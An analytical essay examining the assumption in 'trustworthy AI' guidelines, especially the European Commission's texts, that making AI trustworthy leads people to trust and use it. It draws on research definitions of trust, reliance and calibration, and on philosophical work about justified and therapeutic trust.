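# Whether Trust in AI Depends on Trustworthiness: The Assumption Behind "Trustworthy AI" Guidelines

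## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

"Trustworthy AI" refers to artificial intelligence that meets ethical and technical requirements such as safety, fairness, transparency and accountability. Governments, companies and non-governmental organisations have published many sets of guidelines for such systems, and the European Commission's are among the best known. The guidelines commonly rest on the assumption that if developers make AI systems worthy of trust, people will trust them and therefore use them.

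The assumption that trust in AI depends on trustworthiness contains several claims. One is that people trust only trustworthy systems. Another is that people will trust a system if it is trustworthy. A more modest claim is that trustworthiness is what makes trust justified, whether or not people's actual trust depends on it. Evidence about human behaviour bears on these claims only if the terms are used consistently, and in writing on AI ethics they often are not. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with ethical principles for AI and found that they often conflated "trust" and "trustworthiness".

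### Two definitions of trust

Much of the research on trust in machines builds on a definition from management studies. Writing about people who work together, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and accepts being vulnerable even if it cannot watch or control the other. A supervisor who gives an employee an important account is vulnerable in this way, because the supervisor will suffer if the employee mishandles it. A farmer who plants a crop also takes a risk, but Mayer and colleagues deny that the farmer trusts the rain, because rain is not a party with a will of its own.

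*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) is a review that applied research on trust between people to machines. Its definition of trust covers both people and automation: "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Lee and See chose the word "attitude" carefully, because earlier writers had variously treated trust as a belief, an intention or a behaviour. They borrowed from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, the "willingness" in the 1995 definition is an intention, one step closer to behaviour than an attitude.

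The gap is small, and later writers have mostly closed it. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) define "attitudinal trust" as an attitude that reflects a willingness to rely on someone or something under uncertainty. This is the most useful meaning of the plain word "trust". People do hold the attitude that these definitions describe towards machines, although some philosophers object to calling it trust because they think people can only rely on a machine.

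Both definitions require that the person has something to lose. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) give the example of a loan officer who uses an AI-generated credit score. The officer trusts the score only if a default would be unwelcome and the officer understands that the score might be wrong. Someone who already knows the answer does not depend on the system, so agreeing with it is not a sign of trust. For the same reason, Jacovi and colleagues dismiss experiments in which researchers ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

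### From the tool to the decision

Suppose a hospital gives a doctor a tool that marks chest scans as showing pneumonia or not, and the tool is right on 90% of scans. Everett and colleagues use separate terms for what is true of the tool, what the doctor thinks of it, how willing she is to depend on it, and what she does.

A tool's actual trustworthiness consists of the properties of the tool, and of the people behind it, that justify depending on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust makes the same point about people, saying that trustworthiness "is a property, not an attitude". The tool's 90% accuracy is only part of its trustworthiness. Suppose a fifth of the scans come from children, and the tool is right on 97.5% of adults' scans but only 60% of children's. Its overall accuracy is still 90% (0.8 × 97.5 + 0.2 × 60), but it is far less accurate on a children's ward.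 Trustworthiness therefore always depends on the job. Mayer and colleagues insist that the question "Do you trust them?" must be followed by "to do what?", and Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy only with respect to a particular "contract", meaning whatever people are counting on it to do.

Perceived trustworthiness is the doctor's judgement of those properties. She bases it on the information she has, such as a sales presentation, colleagues' remarks or her first week with the tool, and luck alone can lead two sensible doctors to different conclusions about the same tool. If errors fall at random, a tool that is right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of reading its first ten scans correctly, and about an 8% chance of misreading at least two of its first five. A doctor who sees ten correct readings may think the tool nearly infallible, while a colleague who sees two early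 mistakes may dismiss it as unreliable.

Trust is the doctor's willingness to let her diagnosis depend on the tool. It depends partly on her judgement of the tool, but two doctors who both put the accuracy at 90% may still differ in how much they trust it, because one of them is readier to trust in general, a trait that Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust. The doctor takes a risk only when she acts on this willingness.

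Reliance is the act of depending on the tool, as when the doctor accepts its reading, signs the report and sends the patient home. Mayer and colleagues propose that a person takes such a step when her trust exceeds the risk she perceives in the situation, so the same amount of trust might be enough for a routine check but not for a decision about surgery. Lee and See mention that operators may also trust an automated system and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system she does not trust highly, as the doctor would if the hospital required her to follow the tool.

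Reliance can also be judged case by case. Over 200 scans, the tool will make about 20 mistakes. If the doctor always follows it, she accepts wrong advice about 20 times, which Raees and Papangelis call over-reliance. If she overrules it on 30 scans where it was right, that is under-reliance. Researchers separately discuss calibration, which is how well her overall trust matches the tool's performance.

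Everett and colleagues say "trusting behaviour" where others say "reliance". "Reliance", the older term, is safer because they define trusting behaviour as behaviour that reflects a trusting attitude, and a doctor who follows an AI tool under orders may have no such attitude. They also concede that perceived trustworthiness and trust are hard to separate in practice, because researchers measure trust with questionnaires that cover both.

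*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contains a typical example, a ten-item questionnaire for people who have just used an AI fact-checking system. Two items concern the system's competence, two its honesty, and two the good intentions behind its development. The other four concern the person's willingness to depend on what it provides. The paper labels all ten items "Subjective reliance", although none measures whether anyone followed the system's advice. A single score from such a questionnaire could rise because people thought better of the system, became more willing to depend on it, or both.

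### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The first six items of that questionnaire follow a pattern that also comes from Mayer and colleagues. They surveyed earlier lists of the qualities that lead one person to trust another, some with as many as ten entries, and reduced them to three qualities.

- **Ability** is skill within some particular domain. A gifted analyst may be the right person for the figures and the wrong person to telephone an important customer.
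- **Benevolence** is the wish to do good to the trusting person in particular, apart from any profit in it.
- **Integrity** is adherence to a set of principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Consistency is not enough, since someone can be consistently selfish.

Mayer and colleagues illustrate ability, integrity and benevolence with an employee looking for a mentor. A candidate who knows the profession and the company's politics has the ability to help, but might not bother. A candidate with a reputation for honourable dealing has integrity, but may know too little to be useful. Even a candidate with both may feel no attachment to the employee, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake, because the mentor might use the information to benefit the company at the employee's expense. A benevolent mentor who lacks ability can also damage the employee's career by telling the wrong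 people. A perceived lack of any of the three can undermine trust, though Mayer and colleagues leave open how low each can go before trust fails.

These are qualities as the trusting person sees them. The model's diagram labels them "Factors of Perceived Trustworthiness" and has no box for actual trustworthiness. In the model, actual trustworthiness can affect trust only through experience. When a risk turns out well or badly, the trusting person revises her view of the other party's ability, benevolence or integrity before the next occasion.

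Researchers still use the model to study trust between people. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) starts from it in a meta-analysis of 338 works, and describes the three qualities as largely making up a person's trustworthiness. In the pooled experiments, however, the best predictors of trustworthiness were the other person's reputation and how close the two people were. This finding is compatible with the model, since reputation is one way of learning about integrity, and only 60 of the 2,185 effect sizes came from experiments. But it suggests that people use the three qualities to sort what they have learned about someone, and that they may learn it from other sources, such as reputation.

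Lee and See adapt these headings to machines by replacing ability with performance (what the automation does and how reliably), integrity with process (whether it works in a way that suits the task), and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it). For the diagnostic tool, performance is the 90% figure. Process is whether it works from the shadow on the lung or from some accidental feature of the image. Purpose is whether the company built it to find disease or to cut the number of referrals.

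The last of these pairings is inexact, because Lee and See define purpose as the degree to which people use the automation as its designers intended, and designers can intend harm. Everett and colleagues notice the same problem in a later questionnaire, whose items on purpose concern whether the machine was built for a specific task, not whether anyone meant well by it. They prefer a simpler division into performance trust, which concerns reliability and capability, and moral trust, which concerns whether the system is ethical and sincere. Moral trust in this sense requires only that people judge the machine as if it had a conscience.

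There is some evidence that people judge an AI system's ability, benevolence and integrity separately. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an AI assistant built into an online platform, cites earlier work in which social touches in an interface changed how benevolent people thought a system was but did not change their view of its ability or integrity.

### Four combinations

A system may or may not be trustworthy, and people may or may not trust it. All four combinations occur.

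Engineering is a familiar case of trust in something that deserves it. People cross a bridge without knowing who designed it, and Lee and See, drawing on the organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer, trace trust in engineers to the profession's education and regulation. But people can also trust something trustworthy for reasons unrelated to its trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a well-funded developer that produces both an accurate model and a polished interface, and users who trust the model because of the interface. These users would trust the model just as much if its predictions got worse. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only when trustworthiness causes it, so this trust is unwarranted even though the model deserves it.

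The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is the standard example of misplaced trust. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. Lee and See compare it to the crash of an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control. Both systems may have been good in general. A system can stop being trustworthy when a part fails, while the crew's trust in it does not change.

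Lee and See's example of a useful system that people did not trust comes from the paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits. Lee and See interpret this as a failure to trust. The example is a little less clear than the shipwreck, because rejection is a behaviour, and operators who trusted a machine might still reject it for other reasons, such as the effort of using it.

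Finally, people may withhold trust from something that does not deserve it. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Employees keep bad news to themselves because they can predict what the boss will do, which shows that predictability is not the same as trust. Similarly, a doctor who has seen an AI tool fail on children's scans might refuse to use it on them. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a study of questionnaires, adds that when a system performs badly, an absence of trust may not be enough and active distrust may be desirable. A doctor who has never heard of the tool lacks trust in it but has no beliefs about it, whereas a doctor who distrusts it expects it to fail and guards against that.

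### The system, its maker and the institution

The doctor might be trusting the tool, the company that made it, or the hospital that installed it. Lee and See describe a range that runs from general trust in institutions down to trust in one specific agent, or even one mode of one machine, and they report that trust at one level does not reliably predict trust at another. The reasons for trust can also differ. In research they cite, employees' trust in a supervisor depended on perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation depended on whether they felt it supported them and treated people fairly.

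Most people know little about any particular AI system and much more about the company that makes it, so they may extend their trust or distrust of the company to its products. Duenser and Douglas call this trust transfer. Strictly speaking, a person who uses a chatbot because she has always found the company dependable trusts the company rather than the chatbot. Attitudes to the company and the product can also differ. Someone may use the product of a firm whose values she dislikes because the product works, because she has faith in the regulations it must meet, or because her employer requires it.

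The patient's position is different because she never uses the diagnostic tool herself. Duenser and Douglas point out that a doctor may consider the tool trustworthy when the patient does not, and that the patient has to depend on the doctor's use of it and on the company behind it as well as on the tool itself. A survey answer such as "I trust AI in medicine" could refer to any of these. Some questionnaires separate them. One that Everett and colleagues list has "I trust the system" and "The developers are trustworthy" as different items, and a person can consistently agree with either one and reject the other.

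## What the guidelines say about how trust arises

Guidelines for trustworthy AI consist mostly of requirements for developers and usually discuss how trust arises in only a few sentences near the beginning. Their premise is that making AI more trustworthy leads people to trust it more and therefore use it more. Some guidelines state that people will trust AI if developers meet the requirements, while others state only that people will avoid it if developers do not.

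### The European texts

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines. The group argued in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) that an ethical approach "will generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI". Later in the draft, it predicted that ethics and technical robustness together will generate trust "and, hence, facilitate AI's uptake". The word "hence" implies that good design produces trust, which in turn produces use.

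The draft also calls trust "a prerequisite" for people and societies to develop and use AI, and warns that uptake might suffer unless AI is "demonstrably worthy of trust". It received more than 500 comments before the Commission published the group's final version, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The corresponding sentence in the final version replaces trust with trustworthiness as the "prerequisite".

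The switch between "trust" and "trustworthiness" changes the claim. If trust is a prerequisite for use, people do not use systems they distrust. An employee who distrusts a system but uses it under orders is a counterexample. If trustworthiness is the prerequisite, people do not use untrustworthy systems, whether or not they trust them. A popular but unreliable chatbot would be a counterexample. The group may instead have meant that people *should* not use untrustworthy systems, and a system's popularity would not be evidence against that.

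The fullest statement is in the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a consultation document that set out options for a law. The Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", alongside a lack of investment and skills. It proposed an "ecosystem of trust", a regulatory framework that would give citizens the confidence to take up AI applications. It predicted that clear rules would build trust among consumers and businesses and "therefore speed up the uptake of the technology".

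The White Paper also gives a reason rules could increase the use of AI that does not depend on users' trust. Rules would give companies and public organisations "the legal certainty to innovate using AI". A firm that has put off buying an AI system because it does not know which laws apply might buy one once the law is clear, even if nobody there trusts the system any more than before. A rise in business use of AI after a law takes effect therefore does not by itself show that the law created trust.

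The law that followed is worded more cautiously. According to its first recital, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) aims "to promote the uptake of human centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". This could mean that AI will spread because it is trustworthy, or equally that the legislators want only trustworthy AI to spread. The sixth recital comes closer to the premise, since it gives "the need to build trust" as a reason for developing AI in accordance with the Union's values. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late and compliance had proved more burdensome than the legislators expected, but it still opens by restating the aim of promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI.

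### Governments, companies and researchers

The same reasoning appears outside the European institutions. In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, a study of how AI guidelines use the word "trust", the philosopher Karoline Reinhardt (2022) quotes the Australian government's ethics framework as typical. The framework lists ways AI could benefit well-being, the economy and the environment, and adds that citizens will need to trust AI applications for the country to gain these benefits. The quoted passage makes no claim about what produces that trust.

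Companies tend to write about customers' trust. In a passage that Reinhardt quotes, IBM defends explainable AI by saying that "we don't blindly trust those who can't explain their reasoning". This analogy with trust between people shows at most that people withhold trust when they get no explanation, not that they will trust a system that gives one. Deutsche Telekom asks in its guidelines which suppliers a company should refuse to work with "in order to engender trust". A customer impressed by the choice of suppliers has a reason to trust Deutsche Telekom, but has learned little about how well its AI works.

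Some researchers who advise governments also share the premise. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, supported the proposed framework in its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* and warned that accidents and misuse could undermine "the trust necessary for this industry to flourish". This version of the premise is about losing trust, so it could be true even if safety never won anyone over. Similarly, one case of food poisoning can drive away a restaurant's customers, even though never having had a case doesn't attract them.

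### How often guidelines appeal to trust

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical AI principles or guidelines, most of them published after 2016, and recorded which values each one mentioned. Private companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. Trust appeared in 28 documents and ranked eighth among eleven values, so the idea that ethical AI must win people's trust was influential but far from universal. Transparency, the most common value, appeared in 73.

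The 28 documents give different reasons for wanting trust. One is that trust among scientists and engineers will help them achieve their organisations' other goals. Another is that AI cannot "fulfill its world changing potential" unless people trust its recommendations and uses. The documents also suggest different ways to build trust. Making a system more reliable and less harmful improves the system itself. Education and a "Certificate of Fairness" affect what people know or believe about the system, and could in principle raise trust without changing it.

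One guideline in the collection warns against excessive trust in AI. Jobin and colleagues also found a few documents cautioning that trust could reduce scrutiny of AI producers and weaken some of their obligations to society. This is a serious objection to making public trust a goal of policy. People who trust a company's AI have less reason to demand audits, so fewer people will be checking if the company cuts corners.

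These figures don't show how many guidelines contain the whole premise. A document counts towards the 28 whether it calls for "trustworthy design principles" or predicts wider use. The count also predates the White Paper, and trust received much more attention after the expert group's guidelines appeared.

Reinhardt combined the lists of guidelines from five earlier surveys and analysed the roughly 100 documents left after removing duplicates. The guidelines that discuss trust nearly always treat it as something good that organisations should build, earn, foster or maintain. Only a few mention blind or excessive trust, and few mention that people can withdraw their trust. Reinhardt also finds the guidelines one-sided because they focus mostly on the party that wants to be trusted. They read as if the developer controlled whether people trust it, although people decide that themselves.

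Research papers show a similar pattern. Duenser and Douglas sorted the 172 papers in their sample by the eight principles in Australia's AI ethics framework and found that 108 discussed trust in connection with transparency and explainability. Accountability came next with 23 papers, tied with reliability and safety. Fairness had 20, and contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision) had 8. A paper could count under several principles. The sample came from a larger review of design patterns for responsible AI, so it may contain a larger share of engineering research than the literature as a whole.

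Many of the 108 papers assumed that explanations or transparency would "build trust". The available evidence was mixed. Explanations sometimes made users more willing to trust a system, but transparency sometimes made them less willing. Much of the work on explanations concerned technical questions, such as which features of the input had contributed to an output. Few papers examined whether users could understand the explanations or discussed whether the explanations were accurate. Duenser and Douglas found little evidence on how the other principles affect trust.

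There is also a conceptual reason to doubt that trust simply rises with transparency. In *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in response to the expert group's draft, the ethicist Michele Loi and several colleagues point out that trusting someone partly means being willing to rely on them without checking what they do (Loi 2019). A person who could inspect every step of a system's working would have no uncertainty left and so no need to trust it. But this case is extreme, since most users see only a summary of how a system works and have to trust whoever wrote the summary. Partial transparency can therefore still give people a reason to trust.

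### The argument as a chain

The documents seldom set out the whole argument, but it needs four links.

1. Meeting the requirements makes a system trustworthy.
2. People notice that it is trustworthy.
3. Noticing this makes them trust it.
4. Trusting it makes them use it.

Suppose, for example, that the maker of the diagnostic tool from the previous section works through a list of requirements, discovers that the tool is much less accurate on children's scans than on adults', and corrects the problem. A doctor on a children's ward hears about the improvement, becomes more willing to let her diagnoses depend on the tool, and starts using it.

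Each link could fail separately. The requirements might not cover some other weakness, such as poor results on images from portable scanners. The doctor might never hear of the improvement, or she might remain unconvinced because the maker had also praised the earlier version. Or she might be convinced and still not use the tool because the hospital will not pay for it.

A phrase such as "will generate user trust" omits the second and third links. The expert group came closer to acknowledging the second when it wrote that AI should be "demonstrably" worthy of trust. Following the political scientist Russell Hardin, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) state explicitly in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that greater trustworthiness can increase trust if the population recognises it.

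Even if every link holds to some extent, the overall effect may be small. Suppose that half of the doctors who do not use the tool hear about the improvement, 40% of those come to trust the tool, and half of those begin to use it. Only 10% of the doctors who were not using the tool will then have started (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). These figures are invented, but they show why evidence that people trust a system more after learning about its safety does not establish that many more people will use it.

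The consequences also depend on which link fails. If the second or third fails, people don't use a system that would have helped them. If the first fails and the others hold, people trust and use a system that does not deserve their trust. This is more dangerous, but it would look like a success in uptake statistics.

### Enough for trust, or needed for trust

According to the chain, making a system trustworthy is sufficient for people to trust and use it. The statements about a "prerequisite" instead describe a necessary condition, without which people will not use AI. Neither kind of claim implies the other. It could be true that people never trust untrustworthy AI but also often refuse to trust AI that deserves it.

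Patients who reject an accurate diagnostic tool are evidence against the claim that trustworthiness is sufficient for trust, and people who believe a chatbot's false answers are evidence against the claim that it is necessary. Duenser and Douglas reject both claims because they see trust as an attitude that users may grant or withhold whatever the system is like.

Such cases are enough to refute strict rules, which allow no exceptions. But policymakers need only the weaker claim that greater trustworthiness usually makes trust more likely, and a few stubborn patients or gullible chatbot users do not refute that. To test this claim, researchers have to measure how much trust changes when trustworthiness changes. The wording of the guidelines fits both readings. The expert group wrote that ethics "will" generate trust, which sounds like a rule, but only that a lack of demonstrable trustworthiness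 "might" hinder uptake.

### Whether meeting the requirements makes a system trustworthy

The first link depends on what trustworthiness is and whether the guidelines have described it correctly, while the other three concern users' psychology.

The final European guidelines list seven requirements that AI systems should meet "in order to be deemed trustworthy". People should stay in control of the system, and someone should answer for its results. The system should also be safe and reliable, protect personal data, be explainable, treat people fairly, and benefit society and the environment. Several of these requirements bear on whether a person is justified in depending on a system. A doctor, for example, has good reason to care whether a diagnostic tool is accurate and works equally well for all her patients.

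Others are harder to connect with trust. Suppose the tool is accurate, fair and secure but uses a great deal of electricity. That is a reason to want a more efficient tool, but the doctor is not wrong to depend on this one for a diagnosis. Reinhardt argues that AI ethics has overloaded the word "trustworthiness", making it an umbrella term for everything people consider good. Loi had made a similar objection to the draft, asking what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical" and why the group had not written an ordinary ethical code.

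The longer list has some merit, because people other than a system's user often depend on it. A patient depends on the hospital to keep her data private, and a job applicant depends on an employer's software to treat him fairly. If trustworthiness includes whatever justifies these people's dependence, then privacy and fairness are part of it. Even a company's disregard for the environment might be evidence of how much it cares about anyone other than its customers. But this defence requires the guidelines to specify who is depending on whom, and for what. The expert group's draft says that people might trust the technology, the laws that govern it, and the way businesses and governments are run, but Loi still found it vague about who was supposed to trust them.

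A long list also creates conflicts between principles. If a system records all the data it processes so that auditors can trace its decisions, it may compromise the privacy of the people in the records. If a bank publishes exactly how it scores loan applications, some applicants may learn to manipulate their scores. The expert group acknowledged such tensions in its draft and told developers to document how they resolved them. Reinhardt thinks this leaves too much room for choice, because developers can select the principles that suit them and users cannot tell which ones developers have followed. Two systems could both be "trustworthy" under the guidelines even if one sacrifices privacy and the other transparency. Someone who cares most about privacy would be justified in depending only on the second.

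Laux and colleagues raise a different objection, about the law. They examined the AI Act as the Commission proposed it in 2021, before Parliament and the Council had agreed on a text. The proposal banned uses of AI that created "unacceptable" risks. High-risk systems had to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before going on sale, and any remaining risks had to be "acceptable". Because the assessment's stated purpose was to ensure trustworthiness, Laux and colleagues conclude that the Commission equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk.

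Laux and colleagues first object that this approach treats a system's risk as either acceptable or not, and therefore the system as either trustworthy or not when it enters the market. But a system can become less trustworthy later, for example if its maker retrains it or a public agency uses it carelessly. They therefore regard trustworthiness as something that developers and institutions have to maintain through continuing controls, communication and accountability. Loi had already asked, about the draft guidelines, whether a system retrained on slightly different data is still the same system and whether users should then reconsider their trust in it.

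Their second objection is about who decides which risks are acceptable. Under the proposal, the companies that developed AI systems would mostly judge the risks themselves, and for many high-risk systems they could choose between an internal check and an outside auditor. Developers have the expertise, but they also have a financial interest in selling their systems. Citizens, who may see the risks differently, would have little part in the judgement. This matters for trust as well as fairness. Research on risk has found that people who trust the institutions managing a technology also tend to find its risks acceptable, but has not established which causes which. If trust in institutions comes first, people must already trust the AI Act and its enforcers before the Act can make them trust AI. If acceptance of the risk comes first, trust depends on whether the public finds the risk acceptable,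 and the experts' verdict may make little difference.

The first of these objections is partly unfair to the Europeans. The expert group wrote in its draft that ensuring trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes", and called for a continuous process throughout a system's life. A law also needs some yes-or-no decisions, because a company must know whether it may sell its product. But the objection does show that permission to sell is a poor substitute for a judgement of trustworthiness. The diagnostic tool with 90% overall accuracy might pose an acceptable risk in a hospital where most patients are adults, but a doctor on the children's ward would be wrong to take its approval as proof that she could depend on it.

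### The case for showing trustworthiness

The best defence of the guidelines holds even if trustworthiness does not always lead to trust. Laux and colleagues criticise the European strategy but call it "not unfounded", because nobody can create trust on command. A government can require a company to test its software, open its records to auditors and pay for the harm it causes, but it cannot make citizens willing to depend on the result. Since institutions can enforce trustworthiness, Laux and colleagues consider signalling it the most promising way to create the initial trust that wider use needs.

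A government or company could try to gain trust in other, less respectable ways. People tend to trust a system more easily if it has a human-sounding voice, as Reinhardt observes, but the voice is no evidence that the system is any good. She argues that respect for people's autonomy rules out luring or tricking them into trust, even when trusting would benefit them, and that a system designed to be easy to trust may deserve less trust for that reason. Improving AI and showing people the improvements at least gives them a relevant reason to trust it.

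Even if this method is more promising than the alternatives, it may still work badly. Laux and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. The United Kingdom required detailed annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, in the hope that openness would make science more trustworthy. The reports seem only to have increased the public's mistrust of scientists and the pharmaceutical industry. Signals that reassure most people may also fail with groups that have suffered discrimination, who can reasonably distrust credentials that everyone else accepts. After reviewing research on AI in the public sector, Laux and colleagues judged the strategy's chances of success uncertain.

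Developers who expect to recoup the cost of trustworthiness through wider use could therefore be disappointed. Reinhardt thinks this would be a bad reason to abandon the requirements, most of which have independent justifications. Fair and safe systems do less harm whether or not they become popular. She suggests that society may need institutionalised distrust, such as binding standards and compulsory audits, more than it needs greater trust in AI. The Commission also wanted binding rules, so she and the Commission disagree largely about why they are needed.

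The reason for valuing trustworthiness can still affect what the rules contain. Suppose the maker of the diagnostic tool cannot fix its weakness with children's scans and has to decide whether to print a prominent warning. The warning would make the company more honest and help doctors rely on the tool only where it works well, but they would use it on fewer scans. A regulator who wants people's trust to match the tool's performance would require the warning, but one who values trustworthiness only as a way to increase use would have a reason not to require it.

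## Three meanings of "trust requires trustworthiness"

"Trust requires trustworthiness" can be a causal, normative, or conceptual claim. The causal claim is that people will not trust what is untrustworthy. The normative claim is that they can trust it but are not justified in doing so. The conceptual claim, which concerns the meaning of "trust", is that an attitude counts as trust only if it is directed at the kind of thing that can be trustworthy. On this view, a sailor may predict the tides with complete confidence but cannot trust them.

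Suppose a pensioner hands her savings to a charming adviser who steals them. She trusted an untrustworthy man, so the causal claim is false in her case. Her case doesn't refute the normative claim, because her trust was a mistake, or the conceptual claim, because the adviser was a person and could have been honest. The premise behind the guidelines is causal, so arguments about justification or meaning affect it only indirectly.

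### The confidence trickster and the honest stranger

Successful confidence tricksters gain trust without being trustworthy, which contradicts the strict causal claim. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020), a philosophical critique of the European guidelines, quotes Onora O'Neill's view that trustworthiness helps in gaining trust but is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for it.

The trickster's methods even support the weaker claim that trustworthiness makes trust more likely. He rents a respectable office and forges references because clients look for these signs, which honest advisers usually have. But clients respond to the signs of honesty rather than to honesty itself, and the signs are useful only while they are harder for a dishonest adviser to produce than for an honest one.

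Gry Hasselbalch and Søe apply the same point to technology companies. People might trust an AI developer because it excels at public relations or because its product comes inside a convenient gadget, so a developer may be "trusted" without being trustworthy. Hasselbalch belonged to the expert group that wrote the European guidelines, so at least one member did not assume that people trust only what deserves it. She and Søe still expect trust to recover once companies change their practices.

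Trustworthiness is not sufficient for trust, because an honest stranger may not be believed. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), mentions asking for directions in a foreign city as an everyday case of trusting strangers. Suppose a traveller asks a woman who is honest and knows the way, but three other people have already misdirected him to their cousins' shops. He ignores her advice and gets lost. His distrust was reasonable given his experience, and the woman could not have persuaded him by being more honest. She needed a way to show her honesty, such as pointing to a street sign he could check.

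### When trust is justified

Whether the traveller's distrust was a mistake depends on the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes well-grounded trust, where the trusted party is trustworthy, from justified trust, which is rational, for example because good evidence supports it. A patient who checks a surgeon's licence and references may be justified in trusting him even if the documents are skilful forgeries, but her trust would then not be well-grounded. The normative claim is therefore true by definition of well-grounded trust but false of justified trust.

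Philosophers also disagree about whether a person must know the reasons that justify her trust. Internalists think she must be able to find them on reflection. Externalists think it is enough if a reliable process produced the trust, even if she cannot explain it. This matters for AI because few patients could assess a medical system themselves. A patient may rely on a regulator's approval without knowing how the regulator tests software. An externalist would call her trust justified if approval reliably separates good systems from bad ones, whereas an internalist would want her to have some reason to think it does.

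The reason for trusting matters too, as when users trust an accurate model because of its polished interface. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* sorts cases by whether a system or doctor is trustworthy, whether the patient trusts them, and whether her reason is good. Only two of the eight combinations are satisfactory: trusting the trustworthy and distrusting the untrustworthy, both for good reasons. A patient who trusts an excellent doctor for a bad reason still receives good treatment, but the same reason could easily lead her to a bad doctor next time.

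O'Neill concludes that society should aim for well-placed trust and distrust, not for more trust. The amount of trust is a poor measure of how well people have placed it. Suppose 70 of 100 medical AI tools deserve doctors' trust, and doctors trust 70 tools. Those may be the 70 that deserve it, or they may include all 30 that don't and only 40 that do. Baier similarly warns that exploitation and conspiracy thrive on trust as much as justice and fellowship do, so it can be right to destroy trust.

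The philosopher Naomi Scheman argues that groups with a history of mistreatment can be right to distrust accepted credentials. One reason is that the same credential can be better evidence for some people than for others. Suppose half of skin-cancer tools work well for any given patient, and a certifier approves 90% of those that do. Because the certifier tests mostly on light skin, it also approves 10% of the tools that fail light-skinned patients and 60% of those that fail dark-skinned patients. A certified tool then has a 90% chance of working for a light-skinned patient (0.45 ÷ 0.50) and a 60% chance for a dark-skinned patient (0.45 ÷ 0.75).

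These percentages are invented, but *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that some skin-cancer algorithms perform significantly worse on dark skin. A dark-skinned patient who doubts a certificate may therefore understand it better than a patient who accepts it. Test results for patients like her might give her a reason to change her mind, but more reassurance would not.

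Not all distrust between groups is reasonable. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives the examples of a patient who distrusts a good doctor because the doctor is Black, and a user who distrusts a good AI system because of an antisemitic conspiracy theory about the company's chief executive. Scheman recommends "corrective trust", which means deliberately questioning one's distrust when it matches an oppressive stereotype. Unlike someone relying on such a stereotype, the patient who doubts the certificate has evidence about the institution.

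### Trust that makes people trustworthy

Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car even though they suspect he will misuse it, because they hope that being trusted with it will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, a term that goes back to H. J. N. Horsburgh's work in 1960. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the teenager example from Victoria McGeer, who thinks such trust can be rational even without much evidence of trustworthiness. The parents' hope can change how the teenager sees himself and so how he behaves. Philip Pettit suggests that trust can also improve behavior because it is a sign of esteem, and people often behave well to keep the esteem of others.

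Suppose the teenager has a 70% chance of returning the car undamaged if his parents make their suspicion plain, and a 90% chance if they trust him. If they think an 80% chance is good enough, he deserves their trust only once they have given it. The normative claim can survive this case if it requires the teenager to be trustworthy when he drives the car, not when his parents decide to lend it. But if they need a 95% chance, they would have to justify lending him the car by a benefit other than its safe return, such as his becoming more responsible over the years.

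Pamela Hieronymi objects that such benefits are not reasons to believe that someone will do what he has promised. She thinks full trust includes that belief, so parents who lend the car only for the teenager's own good do not fully trust him. He could fairly complain, "But you don't really trust me." *Therapeutic trust* (Carter, 2022) replies that the teenager could just as fairly thank them for trusting him despite their doubts. Carter also denies that trusting someone requires planning as if that person will succeed. The parents could trust the teenager and still buy extra insurance for the weekend, which would reduce the cost of an accident without controlling how he drives.

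If trust is a willingness to depend on someone, the parents do trust the teenager, whatever they predict. Their case also shows that trust can cause trustworthiness. A correlation between trust and dependability in a study would therefore not by itself show that dependability produced the trust, since the trust might have produced some of the dependability.

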